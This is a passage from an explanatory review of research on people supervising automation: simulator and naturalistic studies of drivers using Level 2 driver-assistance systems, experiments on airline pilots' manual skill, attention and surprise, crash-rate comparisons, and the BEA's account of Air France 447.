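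The experimenters also chose how difficult the event was. If the lead car had moved aside six seconds before the object instead of three, fewer drivers would probably have crashed. Russell and colleagues cite a review by Stanton and Young of early simulator studies in which 40% of drivers did not intervene in time when adaptive cruise control failed. Both that figure and the 28% depend on how much time the researchers gave drivers, so their similarity does not suggest a general failure rate.

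In the formula *r × p × s*, these experiments estimate *p*, the chance that a takeover fails, for a few staged situations. They don't estimate *r*, how often such situations arise. Suppose, for illustration, that a car's owner met an event like Volvo's once in 200,000 km. A 28% failure rate would then mean one crash in about 700,000 km. If the event came once in 2 million km, it would mean one crash in about 7 million km.

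The experiments are much better evidence against the claim that a supervising driver will step in if they know the system's limits and have their eyes on the road. The Volvo drivers had clear instructions, regular reminders and a direct view of the object, and 21 of them still drove into it.

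## Experiments on airline pilots' flying skill and attention

The Volvo drivers had supervised their car for only half an hour when it failed, far too short a time for driving skill to fade. Airline pilots are a better group for testing skill decay because many have supervised automation for most of their careers. Bainbridge expected such people to lose the fine timing of their control movements and the working knowledge they need to diagnose faults.

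An early experiment suggested that pilots lose different flying skills at different speeds. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), pilots who had learned thoroughly could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, calculating in their heads and keeping track of the aircraft's position. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same happens to pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

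### Flying a Boeing 747 by hand

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines each spent about five hours in a training simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They averaged 17,844 flying hours, almost three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off the landing and climbing away) at an airport that most of them had never used. The second pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers and carried out instructions but never pointed out a mistake.

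The researchers removed the automation in steps to test how well pilots flew by hand. They counted a miss when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the course indicator reached the end of its scale. The table gives the misses during the arrival, out of 48 assignments of each kind.

| | Autopilot on | By hand, following the flight director | By hand, without the flight director |
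|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

On the approach, pilots flying by hand missed 3 of 96 speed assignments and no altitudes. The few who left the final approach path noticed quickly and climbed away. Pilots did worse on the missed approach, a busier manoeuvre, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which condition was worse.

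Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact but somewhat rusty. They found no significant link between performance and how much the pilots said they practised. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because pilots missed speeds during the arrival nearly three times as often when they followed the flight director by hand as when the autopilot flew. An experiment with 16 people can easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size.

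### Navigating and diagnosing without help

The same pilots then had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and charts. All 16 had learned this method in their early training, but none still practised it, even occasionally.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
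| Identifying the point at which to break off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots remembered the basic procedure for working the equipment. They made the more serious errors when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without an error. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

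The researchers also secretly disabled the system that alerts crews to instrument faults, and introduced three faults. With one exception, every pilot remarked on every fault, but noticing a fault did not reliably lead to a good response. When the altimeter in front of them lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots left their assigned altitude, including all five who never checked the other altimeters, although 13 pilots eventually diagnosed the fault.

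The third fault corrupted every airspeed display in the cockpit. A similar failure occurred shortly before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until the stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of an approaching stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the rest had 4 to 13.

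Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training rehearses a few familiar failures, whereas Bainbridge wanted it to teach general strategies.

These results don't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before their years with automation. They may always have been mediocre at diagnosing false airspeed. Their hand-flying may also have held up better than their thinking skills partly because it was the only one they practised, since 11 of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off. But only two ever practised with the flight director off as well, and the other pilots' scanning still held up reasonably. The 1971 experiment also avoids this problem, because its pilots stopped flying altogether.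 Together, the two experiments are fair evidence that thinking skills fade sooner than hand-flying skills.

### Recent practice and finer measurements

Researchers who measured manual control more precisely found more cause for concern. In a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University in England, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested pilots of highly automated aircraft on a difficult approach flown by hand with an engine failed. Slides from the RETRE Conference (2009), which appear to describe the same project, list 66 working airline pilots in the sample.

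A large airliner responds slowly, so its path can look steady while the pilot is struggling. Ebbatson therefore analysed the movements of the controls as well as the flight path, using a mathematical technique that separates slow movements from rapid ones. An earlier trial had shown that this analysis could distinguish instructors from students. An examiner qualified to license pilots on the aircraft type also graded each flight.

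In a 2010 study by Ebbatson and three colleagues in *Ergonomics*, an examiner judged a significant proportion of the pilots to be poor at manual flying. Their performance depended much more on how much they had flown by hand recently than on how much they had done so over their careers. Recent practice mattered especially for holding the right airspeed, which Casner's pilots also found hard.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) compared long-haul pilots with short-haul pilots, who make more and shorter flights and so get more practice at landing. The researchers asked 126 airline captains and first officers to fly an instrument approach by hand without the flight director, and measured how far each strayed from the ideal path. Long-haul pilots strayed further, and the type of fleet predicted performance better than anything else they measured. The paper reports that recent practice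 was a much better predictor than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) had already found a significant effect of practice and training among 57 Airbus pilots who flew a 45-minute approach and landing.

Researchers did not assign the amount of practice in any of these studies. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may enjoy it and do more of it, which could explain part of Ebbatson's result. That explanation works less well for the fleet comparison, because long-haul schedules limit practice regardless of pilots' preferences, though pilots on the two fleets may differ in other ways.

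Pilots' self-reports are a poor substitute for such tests. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills*, asked 30 airline pilots to rate their instrument flying and then to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate on all five. Pilots' answers about how often they practise are also vague. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots said they flew without the autopilot "at least sometimes", which could mean every week or twice a year.

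### Why the findings seem to clash

Casner and colleagues reported that hand control was largely intact, while the others reported that it erodes. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Casner's team recorded whether a pilot went outside a wide tolerance, while Haslbeck and Hörmann measured how far pilots strayed on average, so small deviations also counted.

Counting only large errors can hide a difference in how precisely pilots fly. Suppose that researchers check airspeed 48 times in each of two groups of pilots. Both groups hold the right speed on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3 knots in the first group and 4.5 knots in the second. If the errors follow a bell curve, 0.09% of the first group's checks and 2.6% of the second's will be more than 10 knots out, or an expected 0.04 and 1.3 checks. Someone who counts only these misses would probably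 see none in the first group and one or two in the second, and conclude that both fly equally well, although the second group's speed varies 50% more.

The samples differed too. Casner's 16 pilots all flew the same long-haul aircraft, so the experiment could not compare them with short-haul pilots, who practise more often. Ebbatson's task was also harder, because an aircraft with a failed engine tends to turn and the pilot has to correct it continuously.

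Casner and colleagues cited Ebbatson's work as agreeing with their finding that pilots' flying skills were rusty, and they recommended more practice without the flight director. Disagreement remains about whether this rustiness is harmless. Many working pilots fell below an acceptable level when judged by Ebbatson's examiner or against Gillen's certification standard, whereas Casner's team saw few errors that would matter in operation.

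An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning pilots to several months of extra hand-flying or to their normal routine, then testing both groups on fine control, navigation and diagnosis. It would also test Bainbridge's prediction that practice restores manual skill. Her prediction that the skill declines without practice already has good support. Pilots with little recent practice fly less smoothly, and Ebbatson measured this in the control movements where Bainbridge expected it.

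Bainbridge's prediction that newcomers would diagnose unfamiliar faults worse than veterans has had a more limited test. Casner's 16 pilots were all veterans who had learned to fly without an autopilot or flight director, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold if airlines and flight schools cut back that early training. Pilots who learn with automation from the start might have even more trouble with a false airspeed reading than these veterans did, but none of these experiments included them.

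### What pilots think about while the automation flies

Airlines expect pilots to follow the flight closely while the computers navigate, which should also exercise their knowledge. To find out whether pilots do this, Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler interrupted them about every two minutes and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots answered with a number indicating the task in front of them, another aspect of the flight such as planning ahead, or something unrelated to the flight.

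In Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an arrival into New York in a NASA simulator and chose how much to automate the descent. 56% of their thoughts were about the wider flight when they used more automation and 29% when they used less, which is what designers hope for when they relieve pilots of routine work. Thoughts unrelated to the flight were about equally common at both levels of automation (18% and 21%). They made up 21% of thoughts when the pilot was on course to meet the assigned altitude and speed, but 7% when the pilot was about to miss them. When neither pilot was operating the automation, a quarter of thoughts were unrelated to the flight.

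The autopilot steered in both conditions of that experiment. Casner's team did find a difference in the later skills experiment, which compared the autopilot with hand-flying. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 20% of their answers with the autopilot on, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7% when flying by hand without it.

In the same experiment, pilots who reported more wandering thoughts made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and had more stall warnings after the airspeed failure (correlation 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the flight lose the knowledge they no longer use. With 16 pilots, however, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The correlations could also have another cause, such as some pilots being less conscientious about both monitoring and practice.

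Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied the same 16 pilots in the role of pilot monitoring, which includes calling out when the aircraft approaches an assigned altitude. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one made every call. A pilot who misses a callout may still have seen the altitude reading, but airlines treat these calls as a sign of how well a pilot is monitoring.

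In Casner and Schooler's study, pilots' performance did not decline during the watch. The flights lasted only 16.5 minutes on average, so this is a poor test of Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Casner and Schooler reply that laboratory observers' performance declines mostly in the first 15 minutes. They think their pilots avoided this decline because other duties and daydreams kept interrupting the watch. The interruptions also caused misses. Pilots made 82% of the calls that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment.

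When asked what they were thinking about while monitoring, pilots reported unrelated thoughts 36% of the time. They often saved these thoughts for moments when no altitude call was coming up. Approaches had many such breaks, and daydreaming seems to have done little harm there. During arrivals, where one altitude directly follows another, pilots made 91% of the altitude calls that came before they reported thinking about the flight, and 68% of those that came before they reported an unrelated thought.

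Pilots' role seemed to affect their attention more than the level of automation did. At the highest level of automation, both pilots were in effect watching the computer, but the same people reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time as pilot flying and 41% as pilot monitoring. When they were monitoring, their thoughts wandered about as often whether the other pilot flew by hand or used the autopilot. A person who feels responsible for the aircraft may therefore watch automation better than one whose job is to back up another pilot.

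Pilots in both experiments knew that the researchers were assessing them, and the flights were short and busy. Pilots' minds probably wander more on a long night flight over an ocean. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues from theories of attention that nobody can sustain attention perfectly. Airlines need to know how often lapses coincide with something that matters. People have some control over this, as the pilots who saved their daydreams for quiet moments showed.

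### The same stall, expected and unexpected

A pilot who has practiced recently and can see the instruments clearly may still respond badly because the event makes no sense at first. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) separated surprise from lack of practice by having 20 airline pilots recover from the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

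The pilots, who averaged nearly 7,000 flying hours, received a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised it in a moving simulator in the Netherlands. They repeated the last exercise until they got it right. The researchers told them that the expected stall would happen as they crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected one, they said the next part of the session was about illusions of motion, and asked each pilot to rate their sickness on a scale placed low down beside the throttles. While the pilot looked at the scale, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half the pilots met the unexpected stall first. The table lists how many completed each step correctly.

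| Step in the recovery | Expected | Unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the autothrottle before moving the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower it far enough and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim, which eases the force on the control column | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot completed more steps when surprised than when warned. Many did poorly even with a warning, which suggests that the short practice session had not made them proficient. Every pilot recovered safely both times, but with only 20 pilots, that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 14%.

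The surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0, partly because they had to look away from the instruments. Distraction is a less convincing explanation for their choice of first action. Ten more pilots failed to begin by lowering the nose, some because they used strong roll or rudder inputs at the same time. Landman and colleagues think surprised people have to replace their understanding of the situation before they can recall the right procedure. One participant said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". The pilots didn't report significantly more anxiety, so fear probably doesn't explain the difference.

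Because the pilots had just practised the recovery, skill decay cannot explain why they did worse when surprised. An airline that tests its crews only on stalls they expect will therefore overestimate how well they would handle an unexpected one in flight. Landman and colleagues recommend training with varied and unpredictable events, but they could not train their own participants to full proficiency, so thoroughly practised pilots might still perform well when surprised.

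The aviation industry has also developed techniques for pilots to steady themselves after a shock. In *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten airline pilots about one of these techniques. Interviews can show whether pilots find the technique usable in a cockpit, but only a test like the one with the unexpected stall could show whether it helps them recover.

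## How drivers behave with Level 2 systems on public roads

The drivers on the Volvo test track had half an hour to get used to their car. Researchers study how people drive over weeks by lending them a car with cameras inside, or by collecting recordings from cars that people already own.

### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, ran one such study with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024, *Rinse and repeat*) lent a Volvo S90 to 29 people from the Boston area for four weeks each. Its Pilot Assist system steered and controlled speed, but drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel.

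Volvo dealers installed two software updates during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Ten drove with the original software, ten after an update that kept the steering assistance working through more curves and past more exits, and nine after a further update that made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. Analysts noted from the video when a driver was using a phone or the car's controls by hand, eating, grooming or reaching for something. The table gives the share of motorway driving time that drivers spent on these activities.

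| Software | Weeks | Driving by hand | With Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| Original | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Steering update | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| Steering update | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Both updates | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| Both updates | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers with the original software or only the steering update were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. Their distraction with Pilot Assist then more than tripled. Drivers with both updates were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

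The increase is based on only 36 analysed minutes of Pilot Assist use by the ten drivers with the steering update in the second half of the study. Over the full month, weighted by hours, drivers with the original software were distracted for about 11% of their driving time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it. For drivers with the steering update, both figures were between 11% and 12%. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) nevertheless describes all three groups as more distracted with the system than without it. The paper's full-month figures support that only for the drivers with both updates. Even for them, the difference was statistically significant only in the first two weeks, after the researchers allowed for repeated observations of the same people.

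Handling a phone, for example to text, became more common only with the original software, where it rose from 1.3% to 6.3% of the time with Pilot Assist. That 6.3% is less than four minutes of video, or about seven episodes of average length. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds ran from 0.04 to 1,065, so the data don't show how much phone use grew. In the other groups, drivers with Pilot Assist never spent more than 0.8% of the time handling a phone. Massachusetts was debating a ban on handheld phones in those years, and Reagan and colleagues think the publicity may have influenced drivers.

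IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives two larger numbers for the ten drivers with the original software. In a correction, IIHS said they were more than 3 times as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. According to the 2024 paper, the factor of 17 seems to come from a comparison with manual driving in the last two weeks, while the odds of driving with both hands off rose 9.6-fold over time. The share of time these drivers had both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

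The drivers with both updates differed from the others in more than their software. The researchers had recruited them by weekly motorway mileage, and a trainer had emphasised the system's benefits to them, whereas the earlier groups heard more about its limits. They also used Pilot Assist far more than the others did. Any of these differences could explain why they were distracted from the start, and the study cannot separate their effects.

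### Learning what the alert wants

Volvo's reminders respond to a torque sensor, which detects turning force on the steering wheel. In a second IIHS and AgeLab study, 14 people who had never used a system like Tesla's Autopilot drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Autopilot in that car relied on the same kind of sensor. If the sensor detected no hands for a short time, the car showed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. If the driver did nothing, the alerts escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

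The 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 of these escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one driver caused 12 of those. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%.

Drivers had therefore learned to respond in time, but not to pay more attention. As the weeks passed, they more often looked away, did other things and had both hands off the wheel in the ten seconds before and after an alert, and they took their hands off again sooner once the alert stopped. IIHS president David Harkey said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

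The number of reminders is a poor measure of inattention, because in about half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough. The fall in escalations is clearer evidence that drivers had learned the system's timing.

### What 120 drivers did

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sponsored a larger study with a more reassuring result. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent cars from Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo to 120 people from the Washington area, again for four weeks each. Participants drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with automated steering and speed control both on. The researchers sampled 15-second clips and noted whether the driver did anything besides driving.

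Drivers did something besides driving in 66% of the clips with both driver-assistance functions off, 62% with one on and 60% with both on. The differences were not statistically significant and did not change from week to week. In clips where drivers were doing something else, their eyes were off the road 13.2% of the time with both functions on and 11.7% with both off. This difference was also not significant.

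The cars also alerted drivers to put their hands on the wheel. In 331 of the 449 alerts the researchers sampled, the driver already had a hand there. In 83 of the other 118, the driver put a hand back within five seconds, taking 1.8 seconds on average. The researchers examined six of the cases in which the driver did not respond and concluded that these drivers were deliberately testing the system, since they were watching the road in clear weather with their hands close to the wheel or in their laps.

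Russell and colleagues concluded that drivers' behaviour was consistent with active supervision, but they found improper use in 247 (19%) of the 1,295 clips with both functions on. Most of these drivers were on a road that was neither an interstate nor a divided highway, or were driving in the rain. In 45 clips they had both hands off the wheel. No sampled driver had attached an object to the wheel to silence the alerts.

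### Why the studies disagree

The way the two projects measured distraction partly explains the difference. The Volvo analysts measured how much of the time a distraction occupied a driver's eyes and hands, while the NHTSA team counted a 15-second clip if the driver did anything besides driving during it. The most common activity in the NHTSA clips was talking to a passenger, followed by adjusting or watching the instrument panel, which a driver supervising the car ought to do. The length of the trials does not explain the difference, because both projects lasted four weeks per driver.

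A 15-second clip can also hide large differences in how long distractions last. Suppose one driver looks at a phone for 3 seconds every 30 seconds, or 10% of the time, and another looks for 15 seconds every 50, or 30% of the time. The probability that a randomly placed clip includes part of a distraction is the clip length plus the distraction length, divided by the time between the start of one distraction and the next. That is (15 + 3) / 30 for the first driver and (15 + 15) / 50 for the second, both of which equal 60%.

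This objection does not apply to the time drivers spent looking away from the road, which was also similar with and without automation. But the 1,295 clips with both functions on total 5.4 hours, or about 11 clips per driver over four weeks, which is too few to show reliably how one person's habits changed. The Volvo project analysed 31.5 hours of Pilot Assist, 26 of them from nine people. It could follow individuals closely, but a few unusual drivers could shift its results. One person with both updates accounted for 87% of the group's hands-off driving with adaptive cruise control in the second half.

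Drivers' behavior may also change with experience. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal by Dunn and colleagues that drivers go through a cautious learning phase, then an integration phase in which they take more liberties. The Volvo drivers with little motorway exposure fit this pattern, and the drivers with both updates may have passed through the learning phase in days. The NHTSA drivers fit it poorly, because they averaged almost 590 miles with both functions on, more than enough to get comfortable.

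Cooper and colleagues had a better comparison than either project because they studied the same people on the same commute with and without automation. Their 30 novices drove Level 2 cars to work for six to eight weeks and had to leave the automation off one day a week. Drivers used the automation for over 70% of their time on the interstate and chose manual control when the driving was demanding. Warnings became more frequent with use. The researchers found no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting, and said that the patterns in texting and listening to the radio challenged the assumption that automation leads to dangerous distraction.

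People who own Level 2 cars may behave differently from people who borrow one fitted with cameras. Reagan and colleagues cite a study by Morando and colleagues in which Tesla drivers had both hands off the wheel much more than the Volvo drivers did. They also cite interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with Tesla owners, some of whom admitted defeating the steering sensor. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* reports a questionnaire in which 79% of respondents said they always watched the road when driving by hand, compared with 62% when using partial automation. People probably understate such lapses, so the gap is more informative than either figure.

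The evidence suggests that Level 2 systems lead some drivers to look away from the road more, and that hands-on alerts do not prevent this. But no study here shows that a typical driver stops supervising within a month.

### When drivers step in

Camera studies show what drivers do between emergencies. Wang and Zhou studied the dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. All the recordings come from openpilot, an add-on system that can either drive the car or record while the factory system drives, as it did in about two-thirds of them. Some drivers were local to the researchers in Florida, and the rest contributed their recordings. People who fit an extra driving system to their car and share the data are probably more interested in the system's limits than most owners, and may watch it more closely.

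Most takeovers were unrelated to a failure. About 60% of the clips showed a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign. In the remaining clips, drivers who braked or steered had usually begun before the system disengaged, but by a median of only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake often switches the system off, so this mostly reflects the order of events inside the car and does not mean that drivers had been preparing for long.

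In 78.5% of the cases in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead, the safety margin was smaller in the seconds after disengagement than before it. That sounds alarming, but much of it follows from how braking works. Time to collision is the gap *s* divided by the closing speed *c*. If the driver's car slows by *b* more than the car in front, the time to collision changes at a rate of

*−1 + s × b / c²*

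Time to collision keeps falling until the braking rate *b* exceeds *c² / s*, where *c* is the closing speed and *s* is the gap to the car ahead. For a car 40 metres behind another and closing at 8 metres per second, the time to collision is 5 seconds and *b* must exceed 1.6 m/s². Braking gently, at 1 m/s², reduces the closing speed, but the time to collision still falls by almost 0.4 seconds every second. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou estimate that three-quarters of the cases in which the car was closing on the one ahead had settled within five seconds.

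The recordings also suggest that drivers are more likely to take over when the automation closes on the car ahead faster than a person would. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to predict how a person would have approached the car ahead in the seconds before. At a gap of 40 metres, an extra 0.4 metres per second of closing speed went with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second. Adding this measure only slightly improved predictions of when drivers would take over, but the finding fits what Nordhoff, whom Wang and Zhou cite, reports about drivers intervening when the car does not respond as they think it should.

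The Volvo drivers who crashed on the test track had instead waited for the car to act. Such drivers are hard to find in this dataset because it includes a clip only if the system disengaged.

Of 749 takeovers that the researchers flagged as potentially dangerous and reviewed by hand, 43% involved rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of those approaches, the recorded data did not match the video; for example, the vehicle ahead was missing from the data or appeared late. The automation may not have registered the vehicle properly, but the recordings do not show which component was at fault.

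### Whether equipped cars crash less

Looking away matters for safety only if it leads to crashes, and few of these projects saw any. The NHTSA drivers had 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. With both functions on, there were 0.18 of these events per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.16 for manual driving above 40 mph. The manual rate at all speeds was 0.49, but that is a poor comparison because most manual events happened below 40 mph, on the kinds of roads where people seldom use the systems. The rates of 0.18 and 0.16 are based on only 13 and 7 events, so above 40 mph automated driving could be less than half as risky as manual driving or almost three times as risky.

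*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police reports from 17 US states to study many more crashes. It compared Nissan Rogues with the ProPILOT Assist Level 2 system to Rogues with only crash-avoidance systems, which brake or steer briefly in an emergency. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes per mile driven, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

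| Type of crash | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Drifting out of the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |

Cicchino found that cars with ProPILOT Assist had a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways. But they did at least as well on slow roads, where drivers seldom turn such systems on and where the steering function does not work below 37 mph unless the car is following another vehicle. Something else about these cars or their owners therefore probably explains at least part of the difference. People who pay for the option may drive more carefully. The cars may also have had better headlights, since their advantage in lane departures was larger in the dark. In BMWs, Cicchino found no significant benefit from adding a Level 2 system.

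Her comparison does not prove that the Nissan system had no effect, because she knew each car's total mileage but not where it had driven. Suppose Rogues with the system did 40% of their miles on motorways and the others did 30%. If both groups drove equally safely and the system had no benefit, the ratio of the first group's crash rate per total mile to the second's would be 0.40 / 0.30 = 1.33 on motorways and 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 on other roads. The true benefit would then be larger than the table suggests on motorways and smaller on other roads.

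How much drivers use a system also limits what it can achieve. If a system is on for a share *u* of motorway miles and prevents a share *e* of the crashes that would happen on those miles, then, with equal risk on every mile, the crash ratio is

*1 − u × e*

Cicchino cites a study in which Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the software version. At 20%, even a system that prevented every crash while it was on could not bring the ratio below 0.80. For the ratio to reach 0.74, Rogue drivers would have to use ProPILOT Assist for more than 20% of their miles. If they used it for 40%, it would have to prevent 65% of crashes while it was on. Use varies widely between owners. In another study she cites, 28% of the General Motors cars equipped with Super Cruise never had it switched on.

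If researchers had records of when the system was on, they could compare crashes per mile with it on and off on the same roads. They would still need to match driving conditions, because drivers choose when to use it. The NHTSA drivers used automation less in rain and heavy traffic, so the miles driven with it on were easier than average. When Goodall adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of motorway driving, the gap between driving with and without Autopilot shrank. A study of Cadillac drivers found less hard braking with Super Cruise than in manual driving under similar conditions, which is encouraging, but less hard braking does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

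The records also need to cover the seconds before a crash. In the one NHTSA crash in which both functions had been on, the driver overrode the automation by braking before hitting a toll-lane gate. If the records had shown only the system's state at impact, the crash would have been classified as manual.

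## What accident investigations found about failed takeovers

Accident investigators can often reconstruct the final seconds before a crash, which studies of everyday driving miss. After an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took almost two years to find its recorders on the seabed. They held about 1,300 measurements of the flight and two hours of cockpit sound, making the crash one of the best-documented failed takeovers.

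### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

At about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain left for a rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring was 37 and had 6,547, but the captain had implicitly made the younger man his deputy. They were about to cross a belt of tropical storms, and the pilot flying had said several times that he wanted to climb out of the cloud.

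Ice crystals probably blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes used to measure airspeed. When the measured speeds stopped agreeing, the computers disconnected the autopilot and then the autothrust. They also switched the flight controls from normal law, which protects against a stall, to a form of alternate law without that protection.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up. |
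| 2:10:10 | A stall warning sounds for about a second, and again three seconds later. |
| 2:10:16 | The pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again. The aircraft has slowed by about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
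| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. |

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which it could do only by losing speed. The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing. When the long stall warning began, he selected full thrust and pulled back again, although he needed to lower the nose. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell.

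Air France 447 needed very little correction when its autopilot disconnected. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side, with only small changes in pitch and height. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds. The long stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection.

### Why the crew did not recover

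The BEA judged the pilot flying's first control inputs abrupt and excessive for that altitude. He had probably never learned to fly by hand at cruising height, since airline pilots did not normally do so, which makes skill decay a poor explanation. Both copilots had practised stalls in the simulator only at about 10,000 feet, where the speed drops noticeably before the warning sounds, and they had known that the warning was coming. In high cruise, the margin between normal flight and the warning is very small. Regular hand-flying on approaches, as Bainbridge's remedy would suggest, would not have taught him to handle the aircraft at that height.

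During the previous training season, all three pilots had rehearsed unreliable airspeed in a simulator exercise where the speeds disagreed but no warning messages appeared. On the accident flight there were many messages, and neither copilot called for the procedure they had practised. In that procedure, pilots switch off the automatic systems and hold a known combination of pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft safe without a speed reading.

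Surprise better explains the first few seconds. The BEA considered it a normal reaction for any crew, and thought the pilot flying's earlier worry about the storms made it worse. The investigators could not explain why he kept pulling the nose up. He may have been absorbed in stopping the aircraft from rolling, or acting on his earlier wish to climb, perhaps without realising it. The surprised pilots in Landman's simulator experiment often got the first movement wrong too, but they all recovered.

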